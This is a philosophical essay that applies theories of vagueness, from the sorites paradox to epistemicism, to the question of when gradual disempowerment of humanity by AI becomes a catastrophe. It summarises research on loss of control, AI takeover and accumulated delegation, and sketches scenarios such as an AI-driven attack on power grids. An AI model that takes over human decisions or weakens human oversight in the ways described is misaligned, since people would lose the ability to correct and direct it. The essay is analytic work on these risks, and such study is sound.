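# Theories of vagueness and the point at which gradual AI disempowerment becomes a catastrophe

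## Gradual loss of human influence and the paradox of the heap

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government through many small transfers of work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. Researchers who worry about it think it could end in catastrophe, which here means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its future, even if people are numerous, healthy and rich.

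A gradual loss of human influence, unlike a sudden takeover, raises the question of at which step the catastrophe begins. Philosophers have long discussed questions like this, usually with harmless examples such as how many grains make a heap or how few hairs make a man bald. They treat them as problems of vagueness, the lack of a clear line between the things a word applies to and the things it does not. "Catastrophe" in the sense above also looks vague, because nobody has a clear lower limit for "meaningful influence". Few if any published works apply theories of vagueness to AI disempowerment, so any application of those theories to delegation here is an inference unless a source appears beside it.

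### How the influence could drain away

The best-known form of the argument comes from *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper. *Position* begins with why large institutions have served people, however imperfectly. This is partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Economies, cultures and states have needed people to run them, and that need has kept them roughly in line with what people want, often without anyone planning it. A firm that needs workers to operate has to pay them and take strikes seriously, and a government that needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing.

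If AI does the work and the thinking better or more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people for them, and the pressure that came with that dependence disappears without any law being repealed. Explicit controls weaken too. A vote achieves less when elected officials no longer direct the systems that carry out policy, and a boycott achieves less when ordinary people's spending is a small part of what firms earn. Institutions already differ in places from what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues add that powerful optimisation by AI could widen those differences.

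Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults the scenario for leaving out social resistance but gives a usable summary of its three strands. In the economy, AI displaces human labour and then human decision-making. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes which ideas spread, and some of it may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, the result is a bureaucracy that AI runs effectively but that has no working channel for democratic participation. The strands also interact, since economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people hear, and cultural change alters how people spend and vote. A country that guarded only its elections could presumably still lose them through changes in its economy and culture.

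*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) attributes people's acceptance of this gradual loss of influence mostly to competition, since those who refuse to let AI guide decisions fall behind those who allow it. In its account, AI systems first write emails and handle administration, later run complex projects, then supervise whole departments, and in time manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each handover is justified locally by "time saved or costs reduced". Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes about as impractical as switching off the power grid. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), classes this route as "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important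 decisions out of competitive pressure and trust, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

The early part of the process may not look like delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI alone. Such teams might win on efficiency while the values in their output drift from those in work people would have produced without AI. Important work would then already have moved somewhat away from human values, even though a human still signed it.

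Kulveit and colleagues fear the cumulative effect of many small transfers, none of them decisive. The transfers happen in different trades and countries, and outward forms such as elections and shareholding can stay in place throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about what they call accumulated delegation. Each decision could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. For them, the end state requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it, so heavy dependence on AI does not qualify by itself. They represent human agency by a number between 0 and 1, but they set no universal threshold on the scale.

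Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, told an earlier version of the story in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He doubted that there would be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things had gone wrong, though such a point might still exist without anyone recognising it. Christiano also imagines military leaders who issue an order one day and find that nothing happens. The failed order would only reveal a loss of control that had happened earlier, at some stage the leaders missed or perhaps at no particular stage.

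Part of the difficulty is the concept of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the literature on losing control for never establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that it "is not a binary state". People can lose control over minor matters and keep it over major ones, and one group can have control where another has lost it. If they are right, asking which day humanity lost control may be like asking which grain made the heap.

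### The paradox of the heap

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, is usually credited with the puzzle about heaps. Its name, the sorites paradox, comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the ancient Sceptics used it to attack the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
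2. For every number n, if n grains do not make a heap, then n + 1 grains do not make a heap.
3. Therefore, one million grains do not make a heap.

Premise 2 combines 999,999 separate statements: if one grain does not make a heap, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on up to a million. Each statement extends the conclusion by one grain through *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A, then B". The reasoning is hard to fault, since one grain is plainly not a heap and one more grain seems too small a difference to turn something into a heap. (Philosophers, following Crispin Wright, call a word tolerant if such small differences never affect whether it applies.) Yet a million grains in a pile do make a heap. If one instead starts with a million grains and removes them one at a time, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

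A borderline case is one to which a word, such as "heap", neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and which no further inquiry would settle. Many cases that look borderline fail the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if still in doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. If some such method would give an answer, the boy is borderline only relative to the cruder methods. If no possible method would, he is an absolute borderline case, and the problem seems to lie in the concept of obesity rather than in the measurements. Only absolute borderline cases matter for the paradox.

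### The delegation series

Applying the same argument to the handing of decisions to AI requires a series that meets three conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The items must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring items must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the item at one end and false of the item at the other.

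The delegation series is an invented example that meets these requirements. It runs from state 0 to state 100, and in each state after the first, people have delegated one more kind of decision to AI than in the state before. States 0 to 40 are clearly not catastrophes, states 41 to 59 are borderline, and states 60 to 100 are clearly catastrophes.

In state 0, AI decides nothing. People may use software to calculate or search, but a person approves every loan, hires every employee, sentences every offender and writes every law. In the early steps, people hand over small tasks to AI, such as sorting the post or reordering office supplies.

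State 50 is harder to judge. AI systems run most supply chains, do most of the hiring, choose most of what people read and watch, settle most tax and benefit claims, and draft nearly all legislation. Parliament still debates the drafts and occasionally rejects one, and generals still command the armed forces. A determined effort by the public could permanently win back some of the decisions but not others, and it would take decades. Two sensible people could know all of this in full detail, including how such an effort would turn out, and still disagree about whether humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its future. No further investigation would settle their disagreement.

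In state 100, AI systems decide everything important, including what the economy produces and who gets it, what the law is, and when the police and the army act. People may live comfortably and even vote, but their votes have no effect, and they can never change the arrangement.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured delegation on such a scale, and nothing in the literature on AI supports 40 or 60 over any other figures. The series is also simpler than reality. It puts everything on one line, whereas control, as Chin and colleagues say, varies with the level of the goal and with who holds it. It also makes every step small. Handing over command of a nuclear arsenal would be a very large step, and few people would find it obvious that this could make no difference, so large decisions like this have to be imagined as many small ones. The sharp boundaries at 40 and 60 are also a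 simplification. With real words it is usually unclear where the unclear cases begin, as it is unclear when twilight starts. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

With the series in place, the paradox goes through as it did for wheat.

1. State 0 is not a catastrophe.
2. For every n from 0 to 99, if state n is not a catastrophe, then state n + 1 is not a catastrophe.
3. Therefore, state 100 is not a catastrophe.

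Hardly anyone would seriously use this argument to justify letting AI decide everything, but people can rely on premise 2 a little at a time without stating it. When a ministry proposes to let an AI system assess tax returns, its supporters can plausibly say that humanity will not lose its future over tax returns. Supporters of the next proposal can say the same, and so can supporters of the one after that. Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds this pattern in ordinary life, as when someone thinks an unwelcome task might as well be done tomorrow as today, or a dieter thinks one more chocolate makes no difference.

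Suppose a parliament has to vote after every transfer on whether the catastrophe has arrived. Philosophers call this kind of step-by-step questioning a forced march. At state 0 the members must vote no. Each later state is almost identical to the one before, so consistency seems to require another no. By state 60 that answer is clearly false, yet the members never had a good reason to change it.

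Opponents of AI can use the same premise. "If state n is not a catastrophe, then state n + 1 is not" is equivalent, in ordinary logic, to "if state n + 1 is a catastrophe, then state n is". Someone who starts from state 100, a clear catastrophe, and works down will conclude that state 0, in which AI decides nothing, is also a catastrophe. Since the premise can be used to support both complacency and alarm equally well, it is hardly a reason to favour either.

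### What comes of denying premise 2

The obvious response is to reject premise 2, and one argument against it does not depend on the paradox. The logician George Boolos pointed out that a premise of this form implies ridiculous statements as well as plausible ones. Here it implies that if state 0 is not a catastrophe, neither is state 100. Since that implication is false, premise 2 is false.

The claim that one has to accept in its place is hard to accept. The reasoning is short in classical logic, the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false. C(n) means "state n is a catastrophe".

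- Premise 2 is the claim that, for every n from 0 to 99, if C(n) is false then C(n + 1) is false.
- If that does not hold for every n, there is at least one n for which it fails.
- An "if … then" statement of this kind fails only when its first part is true and its second part is not.
- So there is at least one n such that state n is not a catastrophe and state n + 1 is.

That is a cut-off, a sharp boundary between a state that is not a catastrophe and the next state, which is. We can also derive it without mentioning premise 2. Some of the states are catastrophes, so one of them has the lowest number. It is not state 0, so there is a state just before it, and that state is not a catastrophe. Given the clear cases on either side, the cut-off must fall at one of twenty places, from 40/41 to 59/60.

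Most people find such a sharp cut-off very hard to believe. If it fell between the 49th and 50th kinds of decision to pass to AI, and the 50th were setting bus fares, humanity would keep meaningful influence over its future, or some prospect of regaining it, until people stopped setting the fares, and would then lose both for good. This cut-off would mark where the word "catastrophe" begins to apply. It differs from a tipping point, which is a causal threshold past which a process speeds up or can no longer be reversed.

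Some ways of avoiding the cut-off do not rely on any of the three main theories. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that logic applies only to precise language, so an argument about heaps is not a proper argument. This is little help to someone who has to reason about delegation in ordinary language. Peter Unger once accepted the paradox and concluded that vague words, strictly speaking, apply to nothing. On his view, state 100 would not be a catastrophe, because nothing would count as one. Hilary Putnam proposed a solution based on intuitionistic logic, a weaker system in which one cannot infer "some particular n fails" from "not every n passes".

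The main theories all accept the clear cases and look for the fault in the argument. Epistemicists hold that the series has a sharp cut-off but that nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true only if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise. On this view, it is true that some state is the first catastrophic one, but not true of any particular state that it is the first. Degree theorists hold that a statement such as "state 50 is a catastrophe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

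## Vagueness, missing knowledge and disagreement about the onset

Theories of vagueness help to place the start of the catastrophe only if vagueness makes it hard to place, and two other problems can be mistaken for vagueness. People may know too little about causes. For example, there may be an undiscovered tipping point past which nobody can regain lost influence. People may also mean different things by "meaningful influence", so that two people with the same information disagree about whether a state is catastrophic. Vagueness is the difficulty that would remain if everyone had all the facts and agreed on what to count.

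### A test for borderline cases

The philosopher Roy Sorensen's distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases, set out in a 2001 book, helps to separate these difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of murder suspects who had an identical twin. Detectives sometimes could not tell whether such a suspect was the murderer. The discovery that identical twins have different fingerprints made some of these cases decidable. Other cases, which rely on DNA, remain open, but geneticists may settle those too by detecting small mutations. These cases were borderline only relative to the methods of the day, because the uncertainty came from the limits of those methods and not from the meaning of "murderer".

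In a 1902 dictionary entry, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described absolute borderline cases, which no method would settle. He attributed the uncertainty to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not to anyone's ignorance. Unfamiliar situations are especially likely to produce these cases, because people do not work out criteria they have no occasion to use. Gradual disempowerment is unfamiliar in this way, since nobody has yet had to decide whether a whole species has lost meaningful influence over its future.

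One can test a case by imagining that every possible inquiry has been completed, including those that nobody can carry out today. If the answer is still open, missing knowledge is not the reason. Sorensen's distinction does not deal with people who use a word in different senses, so the test must also assume that everyone has agreed on what they are asking.

It is easy to decide too early that a borderline case is absolute, meaning that no inquiry could settle it. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from such examples that inquirers should never give up. That may go too far, but someone who calls the onset of an AI catastrophe vague without first looking for a tipping point could be giving up too early.

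### Tipping points

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how a slow process could end in an event that can be dated. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken the ability of economic, political and military systems to absorb shocks and correct themselves, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She uses systems analysis to explain the mechanism. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections and feeds back on itself, and near a critical threshold even a small push can change the whole system abruptly.

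Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

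A surviving historian could date the attack to the minute, but the attack was only the trigger. In the sturdier world of 2025, the same attack might have caused a few terrible weeks and then a recovery. At some time between 2025 and the attack, the world became too fragile to recover from a shock of that size. With good enough causal models, we might be able to work out when this happened, though the answer would differ for each size of shock. The scenario also ends in visible ruin, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might stay comfortable and keep voting throughout, and there might be no sudden collapse.

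A causal threshold may also be spread over several steps. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that changes can combine to produce a steep rise in harm, or a rapid loss of control, without any discontinuity. They illustrate this with the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which climbs from near 0 to near 1 and never jumps. To apply it to the delegation series, let u be n − 50, where n is the number of the state, and let σ be the probability that people can no longer regain their influence. (The numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki did not calibrate their own curve either.)

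| State | Probability that influence is beyond recovery |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0.7% |
| 49 | 26.9% |
| 50 | 50.0% |
| 51 | 73.1% |
| 55 | 99.3% |

Nearly all of the change happens within ten steps, but no single step adds more than about 23 percentage points. A researcher who knew this curve exactly would know which part of the series was dangerous but could not name the step that made the difference.

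Even a sharp tipping point might not coincide with the start of the catastrophe. In a variant of the delegation series, once the society reaches state 35, competition will drive it to state 100 whatever anyone does. At state 35, people still make most of the important decisions. If a catastrophe requires that they have actually lost their influence, it has not yet begun, although they can no longer prevent it. Someone might answer that people who cannot escape such an end have already lost meaningful influence over their future. Both sides could accept all the research findings about the tipping point, so to resolve their disagreement they would have to settle what "catastrophe" and "influence" mean.

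### What counts as losing influence

Published definitions leave plenty of room for that kind of dispute. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic and political influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

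Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides the idea differently, into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they cannot get food or form social ties. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, but the terms also fit power that people give away. People in state 100 may live comfortably, in which case they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

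It also matters whose influence counts. For Bales, humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator steered civilisation, because the dictator's influence would be human influence. But most of the dictator's subjects would have no more say than people in state 100. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open whose influence counts and which decisions people must still be able to contest.

Some definitions of "catastrophe" may exclude gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. A slow and comfortable loss of influence kills nobody and may never feel like a disruption. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, says that an existential catastrophe must be a single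 event, "the decisive moment of human history". By that definition, a loss with no decisive moment is not an existential catastrophe, however bad it is, so there is no question of when the catastrophe began.

Disagreement of this sort can exist without vagueness. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to combine such measures. Suppose people keep 20% of their former influence over the economy, 50% over culture and 60% over politics. Ana weights the three equally and gets 43%. Ben gives politics a weight of 60%, culture 30% and the economy 10%, and gets 53%. Both hold that people have lost meaningful influence if the combined figure is below 50%, so Ana thinks they have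 lost it and Ben disagrees, although both use precise standards.

The difference shows in how people should react when they learn what kind of dispute they are in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a speaker who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" admits to not knowing that it is seaworthy. Two people who discover they are arguing over an absolute borderline case should therefore both become agnostic. Ana and Ben have no such reason to back down. They could end their dispute by agreeing on weights. They would still have to explain why the limit is 50% and not 49%, and the ordinary meaning of "meaningful influence" would not help them.

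### Three cases of delegation

The test gives different results for different decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, imagine a system that watches hospital reports, waste water and environmental sensors for early signs of an outbreak, and on which a country comes to depend entirely. Officials might say it was unclear whether the country could still detect outbreaks without the system. They could find out. The health service could hide the system's output from its experts for a month, feed simulated outbreaks into the data and count how many the experts caught in time. If they missed nearly all of them, the ability has gone. The case was borderline only relative to the evidence that officials had before the drill. (If the experts caught half, the officials would have to decide what "could still detect outbreaks" means.)

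Observers can also disagree about whether humans still make the law. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally take the decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. One observer might say that parliament still makes the law because its members can vote a draft down, while another might deny this because the members could no longer write a draft themselves. More facts about parliament would not resolve the disagreement, since the two observers mean different things by "make the law". They would have to agree on a meaning before they could tell whether any borderline cases remained.

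An example of vagueness proper can start from a real event that Fujimoto and Benz retell. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. He was right, since sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov clearly had a meaningful say in what happened, whereas an officer who has two seconds to press "confirm", and always presses it, clearly has none.

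An officer might have ninety seconds per alert, see only a summary written by the AI system, and overrule the system once in every fifty alerts. Investigators could learn everything about her training, her reasoning and what she would have done in alerts that never came. Two people could accept all these findings, agree that "a meaningful say" requires a real chance of changing the outcome for reasons of one's own, and still be unsure whether she has one. This seems to be an absolute borderline case, though nobody can prove that further inquiry would never settle it.

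### Whether irreversibility draws a line

Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold on their uncalibrated scale of human agency, so the loss of meaningful influence in their definition of permanent disempowerment cannot supply a sharp line. Their other requirement, that people permanently lack realistic means to restore that influence, looks more promising, because whether people ever regain it does not seem to be a matter of degree.

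But whether people ever regain control is a fact about the future. As Sienicki and Sienicki say, similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, so a description of the present state cannot show that a loss is irreversible. A failure to recover by some date cannot show this either, since a society that has been powerless for 300 years might recover in the next ten. It would also be odd to judge irreversibility by what actually happens, because a population that could take back control with one vote, but never holds that vote, still has the means to do so.

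It is far too strict to call a loss irreversible only when recovery is physically impossible, though that standard may be sharp. Even in state 100, a solar storm might destroy every data centre and leave people in charge of whatever was left. Few would say that this possibility meant humanity in state 100 had escaped catastrophe.

The definitions avoid this with a qualifying word. Sienicki and Sienicki speak of "realistic" means, and Kulveit and colleagues of an "effectively irreversible" loss. Both terms are sensible but vague. Suppose a plan to restore human influence is realistic because it has a 60% chance of success. Lowering that chance by a tenth of a percentage point does not seem to make a realistic plan unrealistic, yet after 600 such reductions the plan has no chance. The same argument works with the number of years the plan would take, or the number of people who would die as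 a result. "Restore" is similarly vague, since people would have to regain enough influence for it to be meaningful.

Probabilities do not settle when the catastrophe begins. Sienicki and Sienicki define a quantity Q as the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss of agency, given that some hazardous process is under way. An estimate of Q could fall from 0.9 to 0.1 as delegation proceeded. That would be well worth knowing, but they add that a low value does not show that the loss has occurred. Someone would still have to choose the value of Q, such as 0.05, below which the means of recovery count as unrealistic.

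Irreversibility could still supply a sharp line in special circumstances. Suppose that people in another society have clearly lost their influence by state 60 but keep a reliable way to switch the AI systems off until state 70, when they give that up too and have no other means of recovery. The catastrophe then begins at state 70, even though "influence" and "realistic" are both vague. Any borderline cases of influence come before state 60, when people clearly still have realistic means of recovery, and they clearly keep those means until state 70. In the delegation series, people lose their means of recovery gradually, so there is no such line.

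### What research on thresholds could settle

Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include finding the "key thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. Fujimoto and Benz call for the same research on military systems. They also want a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggest methods like time-series forecasting or long-term studies might detect it before its worst effects occur.

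This research could supply missing knowledge. It might show, for example, that once too few engineers can run a power grid by hand, a country cannot train replacements before the last of them retire. It might also show that delegation in some field had suddenly sped up, which would be evidence of a tipping point. A formal definition could help with disagreement if people adopted it, because Ana and Ben would then at least be measuring the same thing.

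Neither kind of work would remove the vagueness of "critically compromised". Researchers could set a number below which influence counts as critically compromised, and for some purposes they probably should, but they would then be answering a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a riddle about whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Someone who stipulates that "decapitate" means "remove a head" can answer yes, but has changed the meaning of the question.

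In practice, it is easy to confuse finding a threshold with choosing one. To determine a critical threshold of social risk from AI, Kasirzadeh recommends risk assessment, the study of historical trends, expert consensus and regular updating as society changes, but she leaves the value itself to other work. Risk assessment and history can uncover facts about causes. But if a panel of experts moves the threshold because society's priorities have shifted, the panel has made a decision, and presenting the new figure as a discovery would be misleading.

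### Histories that jump or turn back

Jedlička doubts that events would follow a smooth path, because he expects the spread of AI to provoke reactions that make its course "branch, reverse, or undergo discontinuous shifts". English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI, and protesters against AI development have gone on hunger strike. Different laws and institutions in the United States, China and the European Union would also make AI spread at different speeds. He thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. That is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, although its overall trend is towards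 greater fragility.

Jedlička does not discuss vagueness, but a critic could use his argument to object that the paradox in the delegation series may concern nothing real if no society will ever take a hundred small steps in order. However, a word can be vague even if nobody passes through its borderline cases. A man who shaves his head goes from a full head of hair to none in ten minutes, and "bald" is still just as vague. The borderline cases only need to be possible, and Peirce accordingly defines vagueness in terms of "possible states of things".

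The objection shows that vagueness may matter less in practice than the series suggests. If a coup took a society from state 35 to state 75 overnight, it would skip the penumbra, the range of borderline cases between the clear ones, and everyone could date the catastrophe to that night. The number of decisions that AI makes is a poor guide by itself to whether a catastrophe has occurred, because the loss must also be permanent. If a society delegated as many decisions as people do in state 65 but took them back after a revolution, no catastrophe would have taken place, whatever people believed at the time.

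Branching is a more serious problem for the series. If Europe has reached the equivalent of state 30 and another region state 70, humanity as a whole may not be in any one state, and a single numbered series cannot represent it. A fuller model would need a separate scale for each region and each kind of influence. It would probably contain more borderline cases than the simple series, since a world's status could be unclear because of how its regions combine, even when the status of each region was clear.

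How much all this matters depends on how events unfold. Jedlička grants that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. A society that spent thirty years between states 41 and 59 would have no overnight coup to mark when it lost power.

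## Epistemicism: a sharp step that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that a society that spent thirty years between states 41 and 59 would still have lost its power at one particular step. They think every state in the delegation series either is a catastrophe or is not, and the borderline states are those whose status people cannot know. Timothy Williamson, who did the most to popularise epistemicism, defended it in his 1994 book *Vagueness*, and Roy Sorensen defends another version.

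The ignorance that epistemicists describe is human ignorance. Hawthorne (2022) points out in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that Williamson allows for beings with much greater powers who know where the boundaries lie, and that people could in principle learn a boundary from them. If the being were an advanced AI system, people would be relying on AI to tell them whether they had lost their influence to AI. An epistemicist who accepts this has to define a borderline case as one that people could not settle by any inquiry of their own, which is weaker than saying that no possible inquiry would settle it.

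### The argument from bivalence

Many rivals of epistemicism also accept that classical logic implies a cut-off. They disagree with epistemicists about bivalence, the principle that every meaningful statement is either true or false. If "state n is the first catastrophe" is true or false for every n, then it is true of one particular state, and people just don't know which one.

Williamson argues for bivalence by trying to derive a contradiction from any exception to it. Wright (1994) sets out the reasoning and its assumptions in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. Here is the argument applied to state 50.

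1. "State 50 is a catastrophe" is true if and only if state 50 is a catastrophe.
2. "State 50 is not a catastrophe" is true if and only if state 50 is not a catastrophe.
3. Suppose that state 50 is borderline, and that this means neither statement is true.
4. From 1 and 3, state 50 is not a catastrophe.
5. From 2 and 3, it is not the case that state 50 is not a catastrophe.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 3 is false.

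Lines 1 and 2 are hard to reject, since calling a statement true seems to add nothing to making it. But someone who believes that borderline statements have no truth value can accept both lines and still escape. If "state 50 is a catastrophe" is neither true nor false, then the claim that it is true is simply false, so the two halves of line 1 differ in status. For such a person, line 1 can only mean that whenever one half is true, so is the other. That is too weak to support line 4, which goes from the failure of the left half to the denial of the right half. (If "not" means only "has some status other than true", line 4 does follow, but it no longer contradicts line 5.)

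Wright finds no clear incoherence in this escape, but it requires "state 50 is a catastrophe" and "it is true that state 50 is a catastrophe" to express different thoughts, and most people would struggle to hear a difference. He would rather reject line 3. Two competent people can disagree about a borderline case without either being at fault, so he thinks that being borderline must be compatible with both verdicts. On his view, a borderline case is a matter left open, which does not make both sides wrong. Opponents who describe borderline cases in this way never assert line 3, so the argument does not apply to them.

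Williamson has a more general reason for bivalence. Classical logic and the theory of truth that goes with it are simple and powerful and have served the sciences well, so he would keep them even if he could not fully answer every philosophical objection to epistemicism. He sees three options: classical logic fails, the principle behind lines 1 and 2 fails, or vagueness is a kind of ignorance. But Iacona argues in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing* that one can keep both the logic and the principle without accepting that vagueness is ignorance.

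Sorensen offers an argument for sharp cut-offs that does not mention truth. Two identical people grow from short to tall at the same rate, but one starts slightly earlier. The one who starts first should finish first, so at some moment one is tall and the other is not yet tall, however small the difference in their heights. Similarly, if two identical planets delegated decisions at the same pace and one was an hour ahead, there would be a time when only one had suffered a catastrophe. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finishing line is at least as precise as the starting line. "Has begun to delegate" is far more precise than "has lost meaningful influence", so an hour's lead at the start may make no definite difference at the end. This reply is unlikely to persuade Sorensen, because it assumes that a finishing line can be blurred, which he denies.

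### Why nobody could find the step

Williamson explains people's ignorance of the cut-off by a general condition on knowledge. To know something, a person needs a margin for error, meaning that the belief must also be true in all sufficiently similar cases. Suppose someone judges by eye that a garden cane is under six feet long, and it is under by only a sixteenth of an inch. Her belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because she would have judged the same of a cane slightly over six feet.

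The meaning of a vague word could easily have been different, which Hawthorne calls semantic plasticity. If people had used "meaningful influence" a little differently, the cut-off might have fallen between states 46 and 47. The sentence "state 48 is not a catastrophe" would then have been false, but people would have said it just as confidently. So even if the sentence is in fact true, nobody who says it knows that it is.

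Suppose the hidden cut-off lies between states 49 and 50, and could easily have fallen up to nine states away in either direction. People can then know that state n is not a catastrophe only if state n + 9 is not one either. State 49 is the last state that is not a catastrophe, so n can be at most 40.

Knowing that one knows requires another margin of nine states. People can know that they know this about state n only if they would also know it about state n + 9. They can know it only up to state 40, so they can know that they know it no further than state 31.

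| Claim about a state | Highest state for which it can hold |
|---|---|
| It is not a catastrophe | 49 |
| People can know that it is not | 40 |
| People can know that they know | 31 |
| People can know that they know that they know | 22 |

Each further level removes another nine states. The fifth level of knowledge reaches only as far as state 4, and nobody could have the sixth level even about state 0, in which AI decides nothing. Few people would need the sixth level, but the second could matter. An inspector who reported from state 36 that the catastrophe had not begun could know that this was true, but she could not know that she knew it, so she could not rule out that her report was a lucky guess.

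On the other side of the cut-off, the same margin would prevent anyone from knowing that a state below 59 is a catastrophe. State 59 is also borderline in the series, even though the margin alone doesn't rule out knowledge there. This is consistent, because a margin for error is necessary for knowledge but may not be sufficient.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield objects that if the boundary depends on usage, one might expect a survey of usage to reveal it. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible, until a linguistic anthropologist brings them data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They study the data all night and work out the answer. Schoenfield thinks nobody could resolve a moral doubt this way. Hawthorne replies that Williamson does not think they could either. People may know that meaning depends on usage without knowing how,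 so the data would not show them the boundary. A government that polled the public about "meaningful influence" would likewise learn something useful about public opinion, but not where the boundary lies.

Some critics object that a moral boundary nobody can know is useless, since moral facts are supposed to guide action. Hawthorne answers that people can still respond to an unknowable fact, for example by recognizing that there is a significant chance of it, fearing it and taking precautions against it. He sees less point in deliberating at length about a case that everyone knows to be borderline, because deliberation won't settle it. By that reasoning, a parliament in state 50 might sensibly halt further delegation, but it would have less reason to order another long inquiry into whether the catastrophe had begun.

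### Whether the margin explains the ignorance

Someone who cannot tell by eye which canes are under six feet can measure them. Wright concludes that a margin for error explains ignorance only relative to a method, and that epistemicists still have to explain why there is no better method for a word like "tall". They can answer that everyone knows which property "under six feet" stands for, so only the lengths of the canes are uncertain. In state 45, people might know every fact about who decides what and still not know which of many similar properties "catastrophe" stands for. Wright expects this answer and asks why people cannot know which property the word stands for. Epistemicists then have to rely on the claim that usage fixes meaning in ways too complex to follow, and this claim explains the ignorance more than the margin for error does.

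In the example, the cut-off is not between states 45 and 46, but nobody could know even that. Wright objects that Williamson's argument, which Williamson gives for adjacent states, does not explain this ignorance. A margin of one state would prevent people from knowing that state 49 is not a catastrophe, but it would not prevent them from knowing this about states 45 and 46. A margin of nine answers the objection, because the cut-off could then easily have fallen between those two states. However, the only reason for choosing nine is that it matches the range of states people are unsure about, so the margin cannot also explain why the range is that wide.

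We also have no good reason to believe, even tentatively, that the cut-off lies between 49 and 50. The margin principle does not directly cover this, because it concerns knowledge, and a belief can be reasonable without being true. Williamson has further suggestions about such beliefs, but Wright thinks a simpler explanation is enough, namely that our ordinary standards of justification do not distinguish between neighbours in such a series.

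### What could fix so exact a boundary

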